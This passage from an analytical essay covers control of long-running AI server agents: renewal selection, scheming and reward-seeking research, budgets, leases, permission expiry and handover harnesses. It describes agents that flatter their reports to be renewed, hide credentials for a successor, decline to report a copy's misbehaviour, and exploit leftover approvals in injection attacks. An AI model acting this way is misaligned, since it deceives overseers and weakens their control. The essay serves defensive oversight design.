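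They applied this to several saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The difference in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, while the difference stayed comparatively flat and near zero when the documents set two other authorities against each other. In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for the task. Whether the version from late in training kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

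Højmark and colleagues checked the method on a model that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its scoring. On one coding style, the average difference was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

It isn't clear whether this strengthens or weakens the case for renewable mandates. A model that wanted only a high grade on its current task would be quite close to the agent that the safety argument requires. But Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include models that pursue grades for the sake of something later, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence. Their measure doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of model, which is the distinction that matters for a mandate with an end date.

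Some researchers are also deliberately extending training across episodes. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning across episodes to improve how language models learn from experience as they go. A server agent would benefit from that ability. But if the reward for a later attempt also shapes what the model learns to do in an earlier one, the incentivized episode covers both attempts, even if the developer calls them separate episodes.

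### Routes from short-term training to long-term aims

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a model might come to have a beyond-episode goal, based on whether the goal arises because it helps the model score well in training.

An agent trained in bounded episodes may still develop goals that extend beyond them. "Collect coins" is arguably a simpler goal than "collect coins for the next ten minutes", and training may favour the simpler goal when both earn the same reward. Language models also learn from human writing, which often describes people planning decades ahead, and they could pick up similar long-term aims. If a model with such a goal understands that training would otherwise change it, the model has a reason to score well to preserve the goal.

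Training could also give a model a goal that extends into the distant future, even if no reward ever comes from that far ahead. Suppose a model's goal differs slightly from the one the developer wanted and concerns only today. The model loses some reward by pursuing it. If a small change extended the goal to the distant future, the model would have a reason to do what the developer wants for now, and its score would rise. Training would reinforce the change because of the higher score.

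A model may perform well in training in order to gain power later, which Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) calls scheming. The paper argues that if good performance in training is an effective way to gain power, a very wide variety of goals would motivate a model to perform well.

A reasonable counterargument is that a schemer needs an extra step of reasoning, because it pursues a good score only to serve a later aim. Redwood Research suggests that if the model never uses its reasoning about the later aim in training, that reasoning may fade, leaving a model that pursues the score for its own sake. How these effects balance out in real training is an open question.

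An agent might also behave as though it had long-term aims when it doesn't. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent with a button that gives it +1 in this episode and −10 in the next. An agent that cares only about this episode should press it. But suppose the agent believes that its predecessor reasoned almost exactly as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, and it gets 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too, and it gets 0. By this reasoning, known as superrationality, the agent should refrain even though it doesn't care about the next episode.

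The button stands in for deception, and refraining from pressing it is the worrying choice because it gives up reward now for the sake of a later episode. A chain of server agents that all run the same model is in a similar position. The March agent could hide credentials for the April agent, reasoning that the February agent had presumably done the same for it. Ordinary training would tend to discourage this where it reduced reward, but would not correct it in deployment unless the developer kept training the model there.

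The essay's broader lesson is that short-sighted training is different from short-sighted thinking. Even short-sighted thinking would not be enough for safety, because an agent that cares only about the present could still have a bad goal for the present, such as not pressing the button.

Finally, an agent's aims may change as it thinks about them. A model that mostly wants immediate reward but cares slightly about the long term may come to care more about the long term, because a desire for immediate reward gives it little reason to preserve that desire. Redwood Research thinks this is somewhat likely, but says the outcome of such reflection is hard to predict. It adds that an AI that wants influence and has just passed inspection can do little more about its near-term influence. A small interest in longer-term influence might then guide more of its decisions. The server agent would be in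 roughly that position just after each renewal.

### Training on long tasks

An agent that can look after servers for a month has probably had some training on long tasks. Carlsmith thinks such training changes the odds of beyond-episode goals, but the size of the change depends on how the developer trains the agent.

The direct method is to let the model work for a month and reward it according to how the month went. He observes that a month is still very different from a trillion years. This training puts no direct pressure on a model to care about anything after the month. It penalizes a model that gives up reward within the month for something later, but not one that deliberately performs well for ulterior reasons. The same is true of training on five-minute episodes.

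He nevertheless expects longer episodes to make a beyond-episode goal at least somewhat more likely. A model trained on long episodes has more practice thinking about distant consequences and predicts them better, so training has less to add before the model could pursue a long-term goal. He also has a hunch, which he admits he can't justify, that a model used to caring about a month or a year is more likely to start optimizing for the indefinite future than one used to caring about five minutes.

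The indirect method is to use short training to get long-term results. A company that wants a model to maximize next year's profit can't wait a year after every attempt. It can instead reward actions that look likely to raise profit. If this works as intended, the company has deliberately created a beyond-episode goal. (MONA's approvals are also judgements about the future, so a version of this concern applies there.)

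Carlsmith sees particular risks in this. The length of the episode no longer limits how far ahead training directs the model, and the rewards are less precise than those based on real outcomes. An evaluator might correctly judge that a plan will make the company successful in three years but be unable to tell that it will also harm many outsiders. She would then give a model that didn't care about outsiders the same reward as one that did. But if she is very good at judging long-term value and very hard to manipulate, the model may have nothing to gain by gaming her evaluations.

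He suggests that developers may instead handle long-term work by using ordinary software to connect models into an agent, without training the whole system on the long-term goal its users give it. The server agent is roughly this kind of system. Such a system falls outside his definition of a schemer, though he thinks it could still pose risks of similar behaviour.

The head of operations would have to ask the developer how long the training tasks were and whether the rewards depended on real outcomes or on someone's forecast, because she can't learn this from the mandate.

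### Renewal as a form of selection

Renewal adds a selection pressure because it determines which agents continue. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* states the general hypothesis that patterns of thought that are effective at getting themselves into deployment are more likely to have influence there. To work out how strongly selection favours a pattern, Redwood Research suggests first asking which actions the pattern would lead to, and then how much those actions contribute to its influence in deployment.

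Take a large company with 1,000 agents on monthly mandates. The figures here are invented. Suppose that 5% of the agents flatter their reports, by leaving out awkward faults and describing an ordinary month as a good one. Reviewers renew these agents 98% of the time and the others 90% of the time. After n renewals, the flatterers' share of the agents that remain is

0.05 × 0.98ⁿ / (0.05 × 0.98ⁿ + 0.95 × 0.90ⁿ)

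After 12 renewals, about 39 of the 50 flatterers and 268 of the 950 others are still working, so the flatterers' share has risen from 5% to about 13%. It reaches 29% after 24 renewals, and from the 35th onward flatterers are the majority. A habit of cheerful reporting would be enough to produce this shift, even if none of the flatterers wanted to be renewed or wanted anything at all.

The number of flatterers in this example falls from 50 to 31 after two years, and their share grows only because the others leave faster. How large the share becomes depends heavily on how the company fills the vacancies. If it fills every vacancy from the original source, where 5% flatter, the share levels off at about 21%. If it fills them with copies of the agents that survived, the share keeps rising, and after two years 289 of the 1,000 agents are flatterers. Copying the agents with the best record is an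 obvious choice for a company, and it is much the same procedure as the population-based training that taught Krueger's short-sighted learners to cooperate.

Selection requires differences that last from one month to the next. If all 1,000 agents run the same model with the same instructions and begin each month afresh, there is nothing to select. Differences could come from using several models, from differently worded instructions, or from notes that build up and drift. For a company with a single server agent, selection happens only when the head of operations considers replacing it with another.

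Renewal also selects for good work, which is much of the reason for having reviews, but it can favour traits that improve the report without improving the work. The most serious case is what Redwood Research calls a deployment influence-seeker, an AI that wants to be the one doing the work in deployment. It would give up reward to stay in place and avoid doing anything that might get it removed. If asked to monitor a copy of itself, it might not report the copy's misbehaviour, because doing so could get both of them removed.

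In the central cases, these AIs care about the next selection or the current deployment, not the coming decades. Under a renewable mandate, such an agent would probably do good work and follow instructions for a long time. Redwood Research worries about what it would do if it became too powerful for anyone to remove.

It is hard to say how strong the selection would be in practice. Carlsmith discusses similar kinds of selection that act outside training, including researchers' choices among training methods and the general tendency of self-propagating traits to spread. He considers them weak enough, compared with training, to ignore when estimating the probability of scheming. This seems right for a single company, which makes a dozen yes-or-no decisions a year about each agent, whereas training adjusts a model a vast number of times.

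The argument that bounded episodes keep an agent's goals bounded would be less convincing if the developer collected renewal decisions from thousands of customers and trained the next model on them. The reward for the model's actions on 5 March, for example, would then depend on a renewal decision on 30 March, so the incentivized episode would be at least 25 days long. If the developer rewarded the number of renewals in a year, the episode would be closer to a year long.

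### Renewing the task without favouring the agent

At the end of March, the head of operations must decide whether the servers still need an agent and which agent should have the job. If her choice of agent doesn't depend on the current agent's report, flattery in that report doesn't help the agent keep the job. Flatterers then leave at the same rate as other agents, and their share stays at 5%. She could draw April's agent by lot from an approved pool, or the company could rotate its agents among departments.

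Krueger and colleagues tested a similar remedy called context swapping. It moves the learners among several copies of the environment, so an agent that acts for a later benefit in one copy has left by the time the benefit arrives. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, this reduced cooperation almost to the level of ordinary learning, and with Q-learning no agent ended up cooperating most of the time. However, with only ten learners and copying after every step, agents still cooperated as much as 20% of the time.

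In the simulated news service, context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the shift in users when combined with population-based training. When used alone, it mainly made learning harder. The researchers think it was unsuitable there because the copies of the environment diverged, so the best behaviour in one was no longer the best in another. The same could happen with server rooms, where an agent moved to a new one every month would have to learn which machine always restarts slowly and which alarm everyone ignores.

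Rotation also achieves little if every agent in the pool is the same model. An agent that cares about copies of itself, or reasons about them as in the button example, loses nothing when a copy takes over.

A lottery would also ignore useful information, such as whether an agent has just deleted a customer database. A sensible compromise is to exclude agents from the lottery for faults that appear in the company's own logs and give no credit for an impressive report. Reviewers will make mistakes with logs too, but they don't need to be perfect. If checking the logs lowered the flatterers' renewal rate from 98% to 92%, their share after 24 renewals would be 8% instead of 29%.

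The company could also limit how long any agent stays. If it retired every agent after twelve renewals and always took the replacement from the original source, the flatterers' share would never rise above 13% in the example, but the company would lose some agents that were doing well. It could also refuse to let the developer train on its renewal decisions. The company would lose very little by refusing, but the developer may resist, because records of what customers were happy to renew are valuable training data.

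None of these measures reveals what an agent wants. Redwood Research discusses a more direct approach, the "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer an AI full control over its own training inside an isolated system. An AI that cares only about its current reward should set the reward to the maximum, if it believes the offer. An influence-seeker should decline because accepting might end its deployment, so the test is least useful against the kind of AI that people running a renewal system should worry about most. Developers who train away every bad sign they detect may also end up with systems that are better at hiding those signs. The head of operations has the same problem on a smaller scale. If she dismisses every agent she catches flattering, she keeps both the honest ones and the flatterers she missed, with no easy way to find out how many there are of each.

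## Budgets and permissions that run out

A spending limit or an expiry date works equally well on an honest agent and a flattering one, as long as something other than the agent enforces it. That makes them the most dependable parts of a renewable mandate. But they restrict only an agent's spending and time, and some of the worst things a server agent could do take little time and cost nothing.

### Instructions and enforced limits

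The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how the company's models should behave, requires an agent and its user to share a clear scope. The scope covers which subgoals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or disturb, and when it must stop to ask. It must also include a shutdown timer, after which the model "ceases actions until a new scope is confirmed". OpenAI suggests recording the scope in fixed fields, such as `latest_time` for the deadline and `max_cost` for the spending limit. In its example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the model proposes a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit for making the reservations before it books anything.

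The same scope and any order to stop apply to sub-agents, which are agents to which the first one delegates work. The agent may not acquire resources or create sub-agents unless the instructions explicitly authorize it.

All of this is an instruction to a model. OpenAI trains its models to follow the document but acknowledged in the same version that its production models didn't yet fully do so. A language model also has no clock, so it can keep to a deadline only if the harness supplies the time.

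*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) uses the term soft enforcement for stating a budget in an agent's instructions and relying on the agent to keep to it. The paper cites earlier research in which models often exceeded tight token budgets set this way. Under hard enforcement, a separate program checks the agent's usage after each action and halts the agent at the limit, whether or not it cooperates.

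Even a cooperative agent can only obey a limit it knows about. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested five models on tasks where an approval changed between the agent seeing it and acting on it. The instructions stated the rule. When notified of the change in time, the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models avoided nearly all unauthorized actions, while Qwen and Gemma avoided fewer. Without notice, all five usually took an unauthorized action to complete the task, even when they could have discovered the change by checking. When the services rechecked the approval, they refused the actions.

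The company needs both the enforced limit and the instruction. The enforced limit guarantees that the server agent loses access on 30 March. The instruction lets the agent prepare, for example by not starting a long database operation that evening. One written record can serve both purposes. OpenAI says the fields are there partly so the platform can enforce and audit the scope.

### Several ceilings at once

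Ye and Tan describe a budget as a list of separate ceilings plus a time limit. The agent may continue only while

cᵢ(t) ≤ bᵢ for every resource i, and t − t₀ ≤ τ

Here cᵢ(t) is how much of resource i the agent has used by time t, bᵢ is the ceiling for that resource, t₀ is the starting time and τ is the permitted duration. The sample figures include 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, 10 rounds of work and $5. Breaching any of these limits ends the contract, however much remains of the others.

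Ye and Tan describe an incident that shows why one limit isn't enough. In late 2025, two agents in a research system got stuck asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. A thirty-day end date would have come too late to help. If the costs accumulated evenly, a $4,000 budget like the server agent's would have stopped the loop before the end of the first day.

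They also suggest measuring how close an agent is to its nearest limit by taking the largest of the fractions it has used. With a warning at 80%, the head of operations would hear about the March episode on day 24, or when spending reached $3,200, whichever came first. (She could also let such a warning trigger an early review.)

To test the framework, Ye and Tan had one agent write code and another review it, on 70 programming problems. Under a contract that allowed 50,000 tokens and three rounds, the agents used 3,461 tokens on average. Without the contract, with no token ceiling and up to six rounds, they used 34,606. They solved 52.9% of the problems with the contract and 60.0% without it. The difference is not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. The agents probably never reached the token ceiling, because their average use was so far below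 it and varied so little. The savings more likely came from the lower limit on rounds and from telling the agents what they had left.

These ceilings measure consumption. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a budget with six ceilings, most of which concern harm:

- the number of times authority can pass from one agent to another;
- the total "blast radius", a running estimate of how much the agent's actions could affect;
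- the number of irreversible effects;
- the sensitivity of the data involved;
- the combination of actions across different domains;
- computing cost.

The blast radius is a budget. Each resource gets a value between 0 and 1 for the damage that misuse could do, and using the resource subtracts that value from what is left of the budget. Suppose the company rates its customer database at 0.6 and each test machine at 0.05, and sets the ceiling at 0.7. An agent that has worked on the database can then use two test machines before it has to stop. Somebody has to choose these values, and a careless rating would make the ceiling useless.

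Software outside the model keeps all six totals, and the agent can't negotiate them. When the agent delegates work, the sub-agent's ceilings can't exceed the agent's own.

Muruaga also bans certain combinations of permitted actions. An agent allowed to read confidential files and send outside email can leak the files without exceeding either permission, so the software checks each request against what the agent has already done.

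After the agent's first legitimate action, the test software inserted the attacker's action directly, so the result didn't depend on whether the model would have resisted. In one set of tests, the success rate of data theft fell from 75–100%, depending on the domain, to zero. In others, destructive actions fell from 38.6% to 4.0% and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. The agents also completed less legitimate work, with usefulness 8.6 percentage points lower in one setting and 13.9 in the other. These results are for Muruaga's whole system, including a check that each action fits the declared task, so they don't show how much the six ceilings contribute.

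### How budgets fail in practice

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overran their budgets or spent far more than their users intended. The cases come from public bug reports on 21 software projects for building or running agents. Another 47 entries record missing budget features and similar gaps without a confirmed overrun.

The reported losses are mostly small compared with $47,000. The largest was about $2,150, and another user lost $235 in four days to a coding agent that got stuck repeatedly condensing its conversation history. Khan found no case in which anyone prevented the overrun before a user had paid for it. This is partly because of how he chose the cases, since a prevented overrun rarely becomes a bug report. He says the catalogue shows that the problem recurs across independent projects, but not how common it is.

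Khan sorted all 110 entries by cause. The largest group, with 27 entries, is retry loops, in which an agent repeats a failing action. The second largest, with 22, is costs that operators couldn't see properly. A second person who sorted the same entries agreed only moderately with these groupings, so the exact counts matter less than the kinds of failure. Retry loops are a particular danger in indefinite work because no finished product is due, so nobody would be alerted by a missing one.

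Many projects did have limits, but of the wrong kind. Khan compared three:

1. Some tools count the agent's turns, which operators sometimes treat as a substitute for counting money. In his tests, spending under such limits reached as much as 1,395% of the cap. (The cap was about half a cent, so a few wordy answers could far exceed it.)
2. Others add up the cost after each call to the model. They allow one call too many before they refuse the next.
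3. Khan's own software estimates the highest possible cost before each call and refuses the call if the budget can't cover it. It never exceeded the cap.

Ye and Tan's monitor can confirm that an agent has exceeded its budget only after a call finishes, because the exact token count isn't known until then. In one trial, an agent with a 40,000-token allowance had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it.

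Checking in advance has drawbacks. Khan's default estimator sets aside four to six times what a call costs, so it will refuse some calls that the budget could have covered. It also can't guarantee the cap for models that reason at length before answering, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the usual output limit doesn't cover. For those models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's own controls. The head of operations could also set the ceiling somewhat below what the company can afford to lose.

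Budgets are harder to enforce when several agents share one. If $100 is left and two sub-agents check the balance at the same moment, each sees $100 and spends it. When Khan reproduced this kind of error, the agents overspent in all 30 runs. A counter that makes the second agent wait until the first has finished prevented overspending in all 30. For a single agent, four lines of ordinary code worked as well as Khan's more elaborate software.

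Giving every sub-agent the same scope doesn't solve this. If a server agent with a `max_cost` of $4,000 passes an identical record to five sub-agents, they could spend $20,000 in total unless they share one balance. Ye and Tan require the sub-agents' budgets to add up to no more than the parent's, and when a sub-agent finishes, only its unspent budget returns to the parent.

### Refunds after a crash

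Returning unused money is harder when a sub-agent fails before reporting what it spent. Suppose an agent has $600 and reserves $250 for a sub-agent, which spends $180 and crashes. The other $350 is still available, but the software has to calculate how much of the $250 to return.

| Amount returned | Available afterwards | Possible total spending |
|---|---|---|
| All $250 | $600 | $780 |
| The unspent $70 | $420 | $600 |
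| Nothing yet | $350 | $530 |

Returning the full $250 after the crash brings the balance back to $600, even though the sub-agent has already spent $180. Returning $70 keeps the total at $600, but only if the software has an exact record of the $180 spent.

Often it doesn't. Suppose the sub-agent had also sent a $50 order just before it crashed, and no reply has arrived. If the software returns $70 and the order then goes through, the total can reach $650. Until the software learns what happened to the order, it can safely return only $20.

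Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe a similar case in which a grant covers two payments. Worker B makes one payment. Worker A sends the other, but the reply gets lost. The controlling software waits, decides that A has failed, and returns A's payment allowance to the budget. B uses it to make another payment, and then A's original payment completes. Three payments have gone out on a grant for two, although each step looked reasonable at the time.

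Waiting longer before the refund doesn't fix this, because a payment that never happened still looks the same to the controller as one whose confirmation is late. Zhu and Wang therefore keep the full possible cost charged to the budget until the receiving system supplies reliable evidence, either a receipt for the actual amount or proof that it never accepted the request and can't accept it later. If neither ever arrives, the company writes the money off for budget purposes.

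They prove that this keeps total spending within the grant, and their tests with simulated crashes and lost messages found no violations. The proof assumes that every payment goes through a gateway the agent can't bypass, and that the gateway can cap each charge. The drawback is that some money stays unavailable even though nobody has spent it. This seems worthwhile for a server company, since a person can always add $50 to the budget after looking at the supplier's account. The handover also needs to list any unresolved payment, because otherwise April starts with a fresh budget and nobody is watching for March's bill.

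### How a lease works

Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed leases in 1989 for networks in which many computers keep copies of files from a shared server. Before changing a file, the server needs approval from every computer that holds a copy, and a crashed computer can't give it. With a lease, the server needs that approval only until a set time. If a computer doesn't respond, the server waits for that computer's lease to expire and then makes the change.

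A server agent's lease has the same basic structure, but the main worry is a holder that keeps running after people have stopped paying attention, rather than one that has crashed. The lease goes through four steps.

1. Issue. On 1 March, the company's access system creates a credential that lists the machines, the permitted actions and the end time. The agent can use the credential but can't edit it.

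2. Use. Each time the agent acts, the machine it is acting on checks that the credential is current and covers that particular action. The check has to happen at the moment of the action. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security advisories for three agent products in which it had gone wrong. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent actually did. In the other five, the approval remained in force after the facts behind it had changed.

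3. Expiry. At the end time the checks begin to fail. Nobody has to find the agent or persuade it to stop. But the company must also end everything that depends on the lease, including open connections and any credentials that sub-agents hold. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, compared two systems for coding agents that granted identical permissions at identical times. One withdrew each permission when the piece of work that needed it was over, and it blocked all ten later attempts to reuse one. The other didn't withdraw them, and it allowed all ten.

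4. Extension. The head of operations authorizes another episode, and the access system issues a new credential. If it also numbers the credentials and makes the machines reject old numbers, a delayed request from March can't get in under April's authority.

In the fourth step, a renewable mandate has to differ from ordinary computing practice. A computer that holds a lease on a file usually requests its own extension, and the server normally agrees because the request shows that the computer is still working. But the company needs to review an agent that is still working. If its software extends the lease whenever the agent asks, the mandate is effectively open-ended.

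### Short leases inside a long one

The server agent may need to change the customer database for two hours in March. If it holds that permission for all thirty days, a mistake or malicious instruction can lead it to change the database at any other time that month. Requiring it to ask a person each time means someone will have to get up at three in the morning to approve a change.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose a compromise in which the agent permanently holds a small baseline of permissions. It can get more for a short time without asking a person, but only within an "envelope" that its owner has set in advance. The extra permissions are leases that end automatically. Holding them uses up a budget that refills over time, and when the budget runs out, the agent falls back to its baseline.

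More powerful permissions cost more. In one suggested scale, permission to read something has a weight of 1, to change it 3, and to administer it 9. The cost also rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. One such combination is exposure to untrusted material, access to sensitive data and the ability to send things out or change them. The multiplier is

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

where φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the agent already has. With one of the three elements it is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system refuses the third at any price.

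The agent sees how much of its budget each permission uses while it plans, so it can choose a method that needs fewer permissions or give one up early. Agents may need this encouragement. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. But they admit that an agent has no natural reason to save its permission budget. Showing it these amounts helps only if training or instructions make it try to save the budget, while the expiry works regardless.

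They present the idea as an untested proposal. It fits well with a renewable mandate, because software can handle the short leases while a person decides each month whether the envelope is still right. Under their scheme, the owner may also add a frequently requested permission to the baseline. The head of operations should be wary of doing this. If an agent needs the database for two hours every month, adding that permission to the baseline would also give it access for the other 718 hours, when it doesn't need it.

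### Approvals that outlive their purpose

An agent can keep some permissions even after its main credential expires on schedule. Many agents request a person's approval before doing something risky, then save the answer so they don't have to request it again. These saved approvals can last much longer than the task that justified them.

*When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how eight widely used coding agents store approvals, and the scope of those approvals varies widely. Goose applies a stored approval to a whole tool, Gemini CLI to a base command with any arguments, Codex to commands that begin the same way, and OpenCode to one exact command.

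The researchers then measured how quickly these approvals build up. They took actions that initially required a person's permission and checked how many could go ahead without it after some ordinary work. With Goose, all of them could after one task. With Gemini CLI, 12% could after one task, 44% after two and 84% after 64. With Codex and OpenCode, only 12% and 11% could after 64 tasks.

To test whether this made attacks more successful, Zhang and colleagues ran 508 test cases on six models. In each, an attacker had hidden malicious instructions in material the agent would read. The cases differed only in the approvals left over from earlier, harmless work. With no leftover approvals, none of the attacks succeeded without a person's permission. With approvals from 64 earlier tasks, the success rate was 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst affected model, and 27.9% for GPT-4.1. It stayed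 at zero for Claude Sonnet 5, which almost never attempted the harmful action.

As approvals accumulated, the models faced fewer permission checks, so more of the harmful actions they tried went through. They didn't generally try such actions more often.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested 55 cases on three real products: Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose. Leftover approvals raised the attacks' success rate by an average of 24.9 percentage points. The researchers chose the earlier tasks so that the approvals would cover the later attack. The increase therefore applies to an attacker with some influence or luck, rather than to typical use.

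The comparison also counts every request for permission as a stopped attack. Parkinson and colleagues mention one vendor whose users approved 93% of such requests, so a fresh request would probably stop fewer attacks in practice than in the experiment.

Limiting each approval to the exact resource cut the attacks' success rate to at most 3.9% for any model. Some attacks still succeeded because a later, malicious task could use an approval given for harmless work on the same resource. Tying each approval to the current task reduced the rate to zero, but the agent then had to ask for approval again in every new task.

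The company should therefore delete remembered approvals along with the main credential at the end of each episode. This matters even more if the model behind the agent changes in the meantime. But a monthly deletion wouldn't help much with approvals as broad as Goose's, which covered everything in the test after one task. Narrow approvals that each expire after a day or two would be better.

### When time runs out in the middle of an operation

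The server agent may be halfway through moving a customer database when its lease expires at midnight on 30 March. The expired lease blocks its next action, but as Zhu and Wang point out, expiry doesn't undo an action that has already been sent. The company should choose among three ways of handling this before the episode begins.

The simplest rule is that the agent stops at once when its budget or permission runs out. This is the easiest rule to enforce, and it leaves the agent no room to argue for more time. It is also the most likely to leave work unfinished, such as a machine that the agent took offline for an update and never put back. The damage depends largely on how the agent has been working. OpenAI tells its models to prepare for abrupt shutdown when they plan irreversible actions, by backing up first, doing a trial run, and recording what they did and how to reverse it. If an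 agent moves a database in small batches and keeps the old copy until the end, stopping between batches does little harm.

A second option is to let the agent finish a safe step. The company gives it a short additional lease, perhaps until 00:20, that covers only completing or reversing the current batch. The company should decide in advance which operations qualify, because an agent that decides what counts as unfinished can keep extending its own mandate.

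Setting a latest start time reduces the need for extra leases. If a batch takes at most twenty minutes, the software can block new batches after 23:40 so that the last one finishes by midnight. Ye and Tan's monitor checks the time before each action, but that check alone would let a twenty-minute batch begin at 23:59. Money can be held back for the same reason. Ye and Tan suggest reserving 10–15% of a budget that several agents share, to cover coordination and surprises. Reserving the same share of the server agent's $4,000 would leave the company $400 to $600 for closing down safely.

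The third option is to return control to staff. An engineer takes over the half-finished migration with the agent's notes and decides whether to complete or reverse it. This is the best choice when neither stopping nor continuing is clearly safe, but it requires an engineer who is awake and understands the migration. Midnight is therefore a poor end time. Ten o'clock on a Tuesday morning is just as easy to set and would put the mandate's riskiest moment in working hours.

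These options can be combined. A reasonable default is for the access system to block everything except a short list of closing steps, with an engineer on duty to handle whatever remains. If no engineer is available and the list is empty, the company should at least identify which operations must not be interrupted and prevent the agent from starting them in the last few days before expiry.

A budget can also run out in the middle of an operation, usually with less warning. For example, a retry loop might use up the $4,000 on 12 March. The same rules should apply, because otherwise the agent's authority to act and the money it needs to act safely would end at different times.

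### Harm that fits inside the limits

Deleting a company's only backup takes seconds and costs almost nothing, so limits on money, computing or time don't prevent it, and neither does a renewal date three weeks later. Muruaga's ceiling on irreversible effects comes closer to preventing it, but if the ceiling only counts those effects, deleting an old log uses up as much of it as deleting the backup. The blast radius ceiling can separate the two if somebody has rated the backup correctly. For harm this serious, withholding the permission entirely is safer, which is why the server agent's credentials don't let it delete backups.

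Muruaga also says the system cannot prevent a bad choice among actions that are all permitted and relevant to the task. For example, the server agent is allowed to restart machines, so it could restart the wrong one during the busiest hour of the year.

Another difficulty is that an agent can retain information after its permission to read it has ended. Parkinson and colleagues therefore keep counting an agent's exposure to sensitive data after its access lapses, until the session ends and the system has discarded the agent's memory. Muruaga's ban on dangerous combinations also covers one session at a time. A renewable mandate can defeat both protections. Suppose an agent reads a customer file in March and copies part of it into the handover. In April, an agent with a clean record reads the handover and sends an email, so neither episode contains the forbidden combination. To prevent this,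 the record of an agent's exposure would have to pass to the next episode along with its notes.

Limits that reset every month also don't limit the total. A budget of $4,000 a month allows $48,000 a year, and a limit of three irreversible actions a month allows 36. The head of operations can add annual ceilings, but someone has to remember to set them.

The hardest case is an agent that acquires something during the episode. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives three examples. One agent has permission to spend $20 on a read-only machine and buys a machine at the right price, but it comes with administrator rights. Another is limited to one free worker but uses four aliases to sign up for four, and this doesn't count against any spending limit because the price is zero. A third gets a refund for a purchase, but the credential that came with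 the purchase still works.

In each case, the payment records can be in order even though the purchase has changed what the agent can do in ways the company's original lease doesn't cover. An account that the server agent opens with an outside supplier on 12 March stays open after 30 March unless somebody closes it.

Zhu and Wang propose that separate software quarantine anything an agent acquires. The software checks with the provider what the new resource can actually do, and lets the agent use it only if that fits the mandate. It never gives the agent the underlying password or key. In their own test cases, the system accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. This approach depends on every purchase and sign-up going through the company's software, and an agent that can fill in an ordinary web form may be able to bypass it.

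For routine server work, the company could use a simpler version in which the agent can request more capacity, but the company's own purchasing system opens the account and sets its end date. On 30 March, the company has a list of everything it needs to close.

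## What passes from one episode to the next

The server agent will probably lose its memory many times before its mandate ends on 30 March. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a month of server maintenance produces far more. Developers therefore split long jobs into sessions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in a 2025 post quoted by VentureBeat that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

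Everything the agent knows about the job at the start of a session comes from records such as files, logs and summaries. Developers have therefore already had to solve much of the handover problem, and a company that uses renewable mandates can borrow their methods. But the same records can carry mistakes, habits and unapproved plans from one episode into the next.

### Anthropic's 2025 harness

Anthropic ran its Opus 4.5 model in a loop and asked it to build a whole web application. VentureBeat reports that the agent failed in two ways. It tried to do too much at once and ran out of context partway through, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later in the project, it would see that earlier sessions had made progress and declare the job done.

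In November 2025 Anthropic published a harness that addresses both failures. AI Engineer's *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot* (2026), an account of a talk by two Anthropic employees, goes through its steps. The first session only sets things up. An initializer agent turns the user's request into a list of features, each with a flag that shows whether it passes its tests. It also creates a progress file, a start-up script and a Git repository, which stores every saved version of the code. Each later session follows the same routine:

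1. Read the progress file.
2. Run the start-up script and a quick test, so that work begins from a version that runs.
3. Choose exactly one feature that doesn't pass yet.
4. Build it and try it out in a browser.
5. If it works, save the code and mark the feature as passing.
6. If any features remain, start another session with an empty context.

Each session takes one feature, so a session that ends early leaves at most one feature half-built. The list deals with the second failure, because an agent that finds forty features marked as failing has a clear sign that the job isn't done.

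The team stored the list in JSON, a rigid data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text. They could still overwrite it, so a company that needs the list to stay intact should keep it where the agent can't edit it. One drawback of the list was that the initializer could write hundreds of entries, and later sessions carried out any bad design decision it had made.

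An application can be finished, but a server agent's list would never stay complete for long. Its entries would have to be conditions such as "a test restored the backup successfully in the past seven days", which would go back to failing unless the agent repeated the check.

Simple technology is enough for all of this. In *Long-running Agents*, the software engineer Addy Osmani estimates that a developer can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a short script and a JSON file. He adds that Google's and Anthropic's products mostly make this pattern recoverable, secure and observable at scale.

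### Why newer models need fewer resets

When an agent is about to fill its context window, its work can continue in two ways. With compaction, the software replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary, and the same agent carries on. With a context reset, the software clears the whole context and starts a fresh agent, which reads a structured handover file.

In a 2026 article on harness design, Anthropic explains that its Sonnet 4.5 model had "context anxiety", meaning it began wrapping up its work too early as it approached what it believed was its limit. Compaction didn't fix this, so resets became essential. The problem had largely disappeared in Opus 4.5, and Anthropic dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session. (AI Engineer's account of the talk places this change at Opus 4.6.) With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped dividing the work into one-feature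 sprints.

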